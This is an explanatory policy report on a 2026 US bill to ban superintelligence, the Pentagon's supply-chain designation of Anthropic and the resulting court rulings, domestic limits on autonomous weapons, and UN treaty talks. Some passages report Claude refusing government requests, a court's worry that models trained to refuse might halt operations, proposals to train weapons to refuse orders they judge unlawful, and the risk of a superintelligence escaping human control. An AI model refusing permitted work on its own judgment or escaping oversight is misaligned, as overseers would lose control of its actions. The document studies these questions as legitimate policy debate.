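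Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that recklessness would be enough, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove someone meant to build a banned system. That is a severe rule for such vague traits. An executive who approved a training run knowing it might produce a deceptive model could be at risk, and nearly every large training run carries that possibility. Companies could also lose assets and intellectual property, or be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

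The bill was still in committee in November. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who is planning his own bill, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

### The companies' calls to slow down

Some people in the AI industry support slowing down. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, both endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their bosses did not endorse it. By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were at odds with President Trump over their calls for more government oversight, and Roll Call was reporting industry calls for a pause on the most advanced development.

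The company heads attached conditions to their more specific statements about slowing down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes several from the previous winter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Musk said he would slow AI down if he could.

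These conditions reflect a real problem, because a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the dangerous model still gets built. A law that bound every American developer would solve this problem within the United States, so executives who mean what they say should welcome one in some form. But Casar says that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The companies' earlier promises are another reason for doubt. Sanders's office points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each said they would pause or halt development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to do so.

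Trump rejected the idea at the United Nations on 22 September. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also announced that government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" sounds fake. He seems to have meant the word as a compliment, not in the bill's sense. But he again described AI as a race with China, which made his view of the policy clear enough. The voluntary accord he signed with the companies that month did not commit them to a pause.

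### What polls show

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said that AI was moving "too fast". People can give that answer for many reasons, and someone who objects to a local data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence. Another recent AP-NORC poll, cited by the Los Angeles Times, found that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

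Polls that ask about a ban or a pause are more relevant, but their wording matters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That total combines people who want a permanent ban, as Sanders does, with people who would accept the technology after enough testing.

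In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. It gave no opposing argument, such as the risk that China would catch up, so the result probably overstates how much support would remain after a political campaign.

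### Would a pause make people safer?

The best argument for a pause is that a government can lift one that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody may be able to switch off a superintelligence that has escaped human control. A pause would also give researchers time to develop tests and safeguards that they don't yet have.

A pause would also delay benefits, including the medical breakthroughs that Casar hopes for. If more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by two years would lose two million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 1 in 4,000. Many people who work on AI think the risk is far larger than that. It is harder to tell whether an American pause would reduce the risk at all, because a pause that only changed which country built the system first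 might leave the danger the same or make it worse.

That depends mainly on China. UK AISI estimated a lead of 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, which would disappear during a one-year American pause if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down somewhat without American advances to learn from, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their mutual distrust. But a training run is much easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors could count. The most promising approach is to track chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances by international agreement. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence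 could cause human extinction.

Chip tracking would work well against the largest projects, which need enormous data centres, but less well at the bill's threshold. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations in roughly 290 days, using about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Inspectors could easily miss a site that small. Better algorithms would also let a cheating country do more with the same chips.

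Critics of the bill also worry that the government could abuse its new powers at home. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article, takes the dangers of AI seriously but objects to letting one cabinet department decide which systems may proceed. It cites the losses of Amtrak and the Postal Service as a reason to doubt federal competence, but those losses are weak evidence about a safety regulator. Its warning about political control is stronger, given how the government treated Anthropic in June. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

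Restarting could be dangerous too. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause, and a leading developer's computing power grew fourfold each year, its first new model could use 16 times as much computing power as its last one. Testers would then face a bigger jump in ability than they had ever seen. The department could reduce this risk by limiting how much larger each training run may be than the last. If the pause instead drove away investors and researchers, a later government might struggle to rebuild the industry.

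In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. The bill would not affect most existing products, but it needs a definition that the September bill lacks. Engineers at every leading company already use AI to write code for the next model, so the law would have to specify how much of the work, or which decisions, must stay with people.

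## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and limits on autonomous weapons at home

Since 2012, the US military has had a rule on which decisions about weapons must stay with people. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep stricter limits in its contract, and the dispute led to two lawsuits against the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

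The military's rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who chose the area, the time and the type of target could comply even if the weapon picked the individual target.

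The main control is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and senior officials must approve it again before troops use it. They look for realistic testing, a legal review and a way for operators to shut the weapon off. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military needs.

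The directive is a policy that doesn't forbid autonomous weapons as a class. A Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without Congress's approval but must notify the defence committees within 30 days. It applies only to the Defense Department, so it places no limits on local police or the Department of Homeland Security.

### From a contract clause to a security designation

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of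 enforcing the policy and couldn't see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not foreseen what AI could do with data about Americans.

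"Lawful" is a weak requirement in both areas. Directive 3000.09 is only a policy, so a use that breached it would not necessarily be illegal. Amodei points out that government agencies can legally buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the military and that the military needed it.

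Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March under two laws that let officials exclude risky suppliers from sensitive government work. An early critique in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law. On 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

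| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
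| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stays in force |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that § 3252 deals with covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly in a contract negotiation. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of milder measures. The government conceded that no law supported his ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

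She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence was Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company had worked under the same two limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

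In his memo, Michael also warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and the government didn't rebut it. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before approving it.

The remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to refuse. Lin answered that many software suppliers could add an unwanted function in an update, and that arguing over contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

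### The appeals ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relying on the broader wording of the 2018 supply chain act. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation.

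Katsas pointed to cases where Claude had turned down government requests, and to a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. He rejected the speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. The company had also received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards.

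The factual basis is weaker than it sounds. The best-documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the model's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment.

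But the majority's worry about future models has some basis. Anthropic trains values into Claude, and tests can miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation. A commander can't risk discovering one during an attack. Lawfare's critique, which found serious legal problems with the designation, also accepted that there were real questions about Claude's reliability.

It is harder to see why the Pentagon needed more than its ordinary freedom to buy from another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the May hearing. The company had also repeatedly offered to help the military switch. The government answers that Claude could still come in through subcontractors. That is a fair concern, but a contract clause barring defence contractors from using Claude in military systems would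 seem to deal with most of it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She argued that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Her reading fits the statute's purpose better. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and if it covers any deliberate limit on what a product does, it covers much ordinary software. The majority can reply that the Secretary must still find the exclusion necessary for national security, but that requirement provides little protection if courts defer to the finding.

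The two rulings interpret different statutes, so they don't conflict on the meaning of "supply chain risk". On speech, however, the courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive in the same dispute, partly because Lin was also judging the President's order and Hegseth's wider ban. A refused contract term might explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude in its own systems, but not why it tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work.

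### Where the case stands

A week after Lin's ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about the designation under the 2018 act, which her order didn't affect. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat that designation as binding, which means finding any Anthropic products in their military work and removing them when officials tell them to. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a separate action under export law.

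On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

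The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling in California make a rehearing more likely than usual.

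The result also matters to other suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that companies may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. That would be a loss, since suppliers often know about a product's weaknesses before anyone else does.

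### Contract, directive or statute

The best argument for limits in a supplier's contract is that the supplier knows its product. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and it told the Pentagon that its proposals were based on how the model fails and were not meant to second-guess military operations. A contract can also take effect in weeks, long before Congress passes a law.

But a contract binds only one supplier. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the refusal may have changed little beyond which company's model the military uses. Hegseth also raised a democratic objection, which he put crudely but which deserves an answer. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not a chief executive. People who like Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a supplier that withheld its software from a war they supported.

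A directive leaves the decision with officials who know the threats, including the classified ones, and who answer to an elected president. They can revise it as weapons change, and a soldier who ignores it can face discipline. Its weakness is that the people it restrains also write it. In a memo on 9 January, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. A secretary with that outlook could loosen Directive 3000.09 just as quickly.

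A statute binds every supplier, every agency and the next president, and Congress has to debate it in public. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. A statute would also fit the Pentagon's position, because a use that Congress prohibited would no longer be lawful, and every "all lawful uses" contract would automatically exclude it. But legislators work slowly and may get a definition wrong, and a statute could leave troops facing an enemy that has no such rule.

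This drawback is serious in a foreign war but much less so inside the United States, where there is normally no enemy army to keep up with. It therefore makes sense for Congress to set the limits at home and for the Pentagon to keep control over most of the detailed rules for combat. Suppliers should still be free to disclose what their models can't do reliably and to decline a sale, without the government treating them as saboteurs.

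### A ban on domestic use

Amodei proposes much the same division. In his June essay, he accepts that a democracy may need fully autonomous weapons against a foreign enemy, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. He sees no justification for using them against Americans, and wants the ban to cover law enforcement as well as the military. His main fear is that a government could use an automated drone army to keep itself in power. A large crackdown needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse illegal orders, but a drone army might need only a few people.

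Existing law covers parts of this:

- The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law. It has exceptions, notably the Insurrection Act, and it doesn't apply to police.
- A federal law from 2018 bars people from flying armed drones without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. It doesn't cover robots on the ground.
- North Dakota has barred its police from arming drones with lethal weapons since 2015, but the law leaves room for less lethal ones such as tear gas.

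These rules depend on who uses the weapon or what it carries, not on whether a person decides to attack. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on large Pentagon AI suppliers, but that bill concerns incident reports, not limits on weapons. A treaty from the United Nations talks would mainly govern war, so it might not cover police use.

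Amodei's proposal is one short paragraph, and a law based on it would need to define "fully autonomous". Suppose a police department has 30 armed drones that find suspects but need an officer's approval to fire. If one officer handles all 30 and each drone sends a request every minute, the officer has two seconds for each decision. A law that banned only "fully autonomous" weapons would allow this because a person approves every shot, even though the officer can't exercise much judgment in two seconds.

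A ban could also cover too much. An air base in Virginia might need a system that automatically shoots down incoming drones, because a person would react too slowly. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for some defensive systems of this kind, and a domestic ban should exempt weapons that attack only uncrewed objects.

A better rule would require an identified officer to approve each use of force against a particular person, after seeing current evidence and with enough time to refuse. The rule should cover electric shocks and tear gas as well as bullets, since a government could break up protests with automated weapons that rarely kill anyone.

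The rule would leave current police practice mostly unchanged. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. That was controversial, but the rule would not have prevented it, because a person made the decision. States and cities that object to armed police robots of any kind would need a separate law.

### An off switch that answers to a court

Amodei also proposes that autonomous weapons in general, and especially the systems that coordinate them, respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. A court or a suitably designed legal panel could control an off switch. Developers could also train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority, and a law could require both the switch and the training.

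The most obvious difficulty is time, because a court could stop a campaign of this kind but not its first strikes. Even if a judge issued an emergency order within a day, 100 drones that could each attack once an hour would have had time for 2,400 attacks.

Contested cases take much longer. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction in California. The appeals court in Washington expedited Anthropic's case but still took 200 days from filing to judgment. Court challenges to domestic troop deployments have been similarly slow. In June 2025, a judge ordered President Trump to return control of National Guard troops in Los Angeles to California's governor. An appeals court suspended the order the same day, and the judge did not rule that the deployment had broken the Posse Comitatus Act until September.

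Congress could deal with much of this by requiring autonomous weapons inside the United States to stay locked unless a judge or panel issued a permission that expired after, say, 24 hours. Court delays would then leave the weapons locked. This would be a bad rule for a foreign war, because an enemy that jammed the renewal signal could disarm American forces. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they keep working when communications fail, so making them depend on a signal gives up some of that advantage.

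Secrecy is a harder problem, because a court can't switch off a system it doesn't know exists, and the government would probably classify the details of its most capable weapons. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance shows that judges can handle secret cases, but it usually hears only from the government and has approved the great majority of requests. A weapons panel would need lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government, a full list of the systems it covers, and its own engineers to check that the switch works. Whoever has physical control of a weapon can eventually remove its lock, so the panel would also need a way to detect tampering. Officers and technicians would still have to be willing to refuse to take part.

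Judges may not want the job either. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, objecting to "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If a court won't interfere with what the Pentagon buys during a war, it is unlikely to disable a weapon during a battle. Courts have been more willing to act when the government uses force at home, which is another reason to start there.

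The proposal to train weapons to recognise legitimate authority avoids the delay, since the check would be inside the weapon. But the model would have to judge whether an order was lawful, often with little information, and someone who forged a court order might be able to disable it. The proposal also closely resembles what the Pentagon fears from Anthropic. Under the September ruling, a company that, without the Pentagon's agreement, trained a military model to refuse unlawful orders could itself become a supply-chain risk. A supplier could safely build such a check only if Congress required it or the Pentagon asked for it.

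## United Nations talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons

Limits set by Congress would not bind other countries' armies. Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, but they did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

### The forum and the rule of consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its restrictions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Supporters of a treaty want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

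The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a protocol that it would not have to join. Countries with large arms programmes have a reason to block one, because other governments would judge those countries' weapons by the new standard even if they did not sign it.

In 2016 the parties set up an expert group, open to all of them. In 2023 they told it to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The group met for 30 days over three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

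The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions aren't binding. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. A second passed in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third in 2025 with 156 votes in favour, according to the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, 163 states backed a fourth, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

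These totals overstate support for a treaty. The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution (80/57) asked states only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate binding rules in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are 55% of the parties, which would be enough in a vote but is far short of consensus.

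### What the draft would ban and what it would regulate

The drafts follow a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) is the fullest version that is easy to compare with real weapons.

The draft's first tier would ban the use of weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. The draft would also ban any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires.

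The second tier applies to all other autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and should make sure it can't significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement.

The first tier mostly repeats existing law, because indiscriminate weapons are already illegal. The second tier would change more in practice, but most of it uses "should" rather than "must".

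Campaigners want the rules to require "meaningful human control". They generally mean that a person must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to answer for what it hits. The December draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, and the final version refers to "control and human judgment". Italy's delegate said people can exercise this "directly or indirectly", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

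A commander might tell a drone at noon to attack any artillery it finds in a certain valley, and the drone might destroy a gun at two o'clock. The commander would have controlled the attack indirectly, by choosing the valley and the type of target. Many campaigners would want to know whether anyone could see what had moved into the valley since noon. Türkiye said it understands that the wording doesn't require constant direct control, according to a second United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. A state could then claim human control over almost any weapon that a person had switched on. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows similarly broad claims.

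The other long dispute was over which weapons the rules cover. Under paragraph 25 of the group's final report, a system counts if it can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without any action by its human operator. In den Bosch put on record that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. A weapon also counts if people give it only a category of targets and it picks the individual ones, but not if they chose the particular target themselves, such as a formation they had already spotted.

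In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholar Aurel Sari finds a problem with this definition. The final wording covers any components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts covered only those "functionally integrated" with a weapon. In a modern network, many sensors might pass data to many weapons, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance exactly what the autonomous weapon consists of, and an army might have to review the legality of a radar because it could contribute to an attack.

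The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, the cuts removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil complained that they also removed the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified weapons. These reviews matter because a software update can change what a weapon attacks.

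### Two weapons under the draft

Many warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late.

The gun would probably count as an autonomous weapon because it can kill people, even though the missiles it is designed to shoot down have no crew. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the two crew members survived only because they ejected. A navy could still easily comply with the rules, because the gun has a short range, it fires at a narrow type of target, and the captain can turn it off near an airport.

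A drone might search a district for two hours and attack anyone who looks like an armed fighter. If it recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters, then in a town with 50 fighters and 5,000 civilians it would pick out about 48 fighters and 50 civilians. Along a trench with 50 fighters and 20 civilians nearby, it would pick out about 48 fighters and probably no civilians. The drone could be unlawful in the town and arguably lawful at the trench, so a test score alone isn't enough to determine whether a weapon is legal. Even at the trench, it might attack fighters who were wounded or trying to surrender, and killing them is a war crime.

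| | Ship's missile-defence gun | Drone that hunts people by profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September definition of an autonomous weapon | Probably covered | Covered |
| December ban on effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Allowed in open sea | Banned in the town, arguable at the trench |
| December advice to attack only "military objects" | Met | Not met, because people aren't objects |
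| Red Cross proposal to ban weapons that target people | Allowed | Banned |

Under the September text, only the general rules of humanitarian law and the loose requirement of human control would restrict the drone, and its owner would judge whether it complied.

The last row comes from *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law. The ICRC wants to ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't create a serious risk of unlawful killing. It also expects that police, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

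The ICRC would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and commuters in the afternoon. The rule is clearer than "human control" because an engineer can design a weapon to meet it and a commander can tell when an order breaks it. It is imperfect because a tank's crew may be surrendering, but it would distinguish the ship's gun from the drone without anyone having to measure human judgement.

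### What the November conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

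After negotiating overnight, the parties agreed early on 21 November that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but said that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The new task goes further than listing elements, and much further than the 2021 review conference, which only sent the subject back to the experts. But the parties will again need consensus in 2028, and the November decision does not make the objectors more likely to drop their objections.

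### Why states disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that general principles are too vague for weapons that choose their own targets. Austria warned in September that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand wants shared standards that last. Brazil called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria made a similar call on behalf of the convention's African members. The Philippines said that great powers shouldn't settle the matter among themselves, since the consequences would affect everyone.

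The United States holds that existing law is enough. It welcomed the September definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, but wanted more time to work out how current law applies, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In 2021 it said a non-binding text would help clarify the law, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* ("International community fails to outlaw so-called killer robots") reported. It has also pointed to the benefits of these weapons, including precision. A more accurate weapon could kill fewer civilians. That is a reason for a treaty to permit accurate weapons, but it doesn't show that a treaty is unnecessary.

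Russia's delegate went further, seeing no convincing case for new restrictions and arguing that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. The delegate wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Russia also opposes moving the subject to any other forum, and keeping it in the expert group would protect Russia's veto.

China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. China has said for years that it could support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal defined these very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon would count only if nobody could switch it off once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign the ban without giving up any useful one.

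India, which faces two nuclear-armed neighbours, told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". It doesn't want rules that stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research, and it favours more structured discussion in the expert group. Türkiye rejects a binding instrument outright.

Several American allies hold positions in between. France said it could accept negotiations but would work towards any mandate that all parties supported, and Britain also made keeping the consensus its priority. Singapore warned that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

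### Verifying a limit on software

Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval. A state could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other version the next day.

Inspectors would need to see the weapons' code, which states guard closely. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report should require a country to share source code or training data. The December draft did not provide for international inspections and left legal reviews and investigations to each state.

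Battlefield evidence is also weak. A wrecked drone may show that it had the hardware to find its own targets, but not whether a person approved its last attack. A News notes that public information often can't establish how far people were involved in a given attack. This makes the removal of traceability from the September text especially damaging. If each weapon kept a protected record of what its sensors detected, what its software concluded and what its operator approved, investigators could at least reconstruct a suspicious strike. A state could still falsify or withhold the record, but its own military courts would have evidence to examine.

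A ban can be useful even if verification is weak. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely. But armies had little need for them. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, so states would be more tempted to cheat.

### What current wars show

A UN panel reported in March 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack may have taken place in Libya, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* ("UN talks fail to launch negotiations on 'killer robots'"). ThePrint reported in March 2026 that armies have since used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Campaigners told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases, but not yet on a large scale.

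In Ukraine, operators commonly choose a target on a screen and let software steer the drone for the last stretch, after jamming has cut the radio link. Paragraph 25 probably excludes this method because a person chose the specific target. The next step is for a drone that loses its link to search for a new target by itself, which could take only a software update. A treaty would be easier to agree on before armies depend on that ability.

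Ukraine's military relies on drones more than almost any other country's. Yet according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol. It may have taken this position partly because Russia was leading the obstruction.

### A treaty without the great powers

Campaigners have long wanted willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, which works by consensus, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. In the 1990s, the CCW produced only a weak protocol on mines. Canada then led separate talks that ended in a total ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Norway led similar talks that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. About 160 countries now belong to the first treaty and just over 110 to the second.

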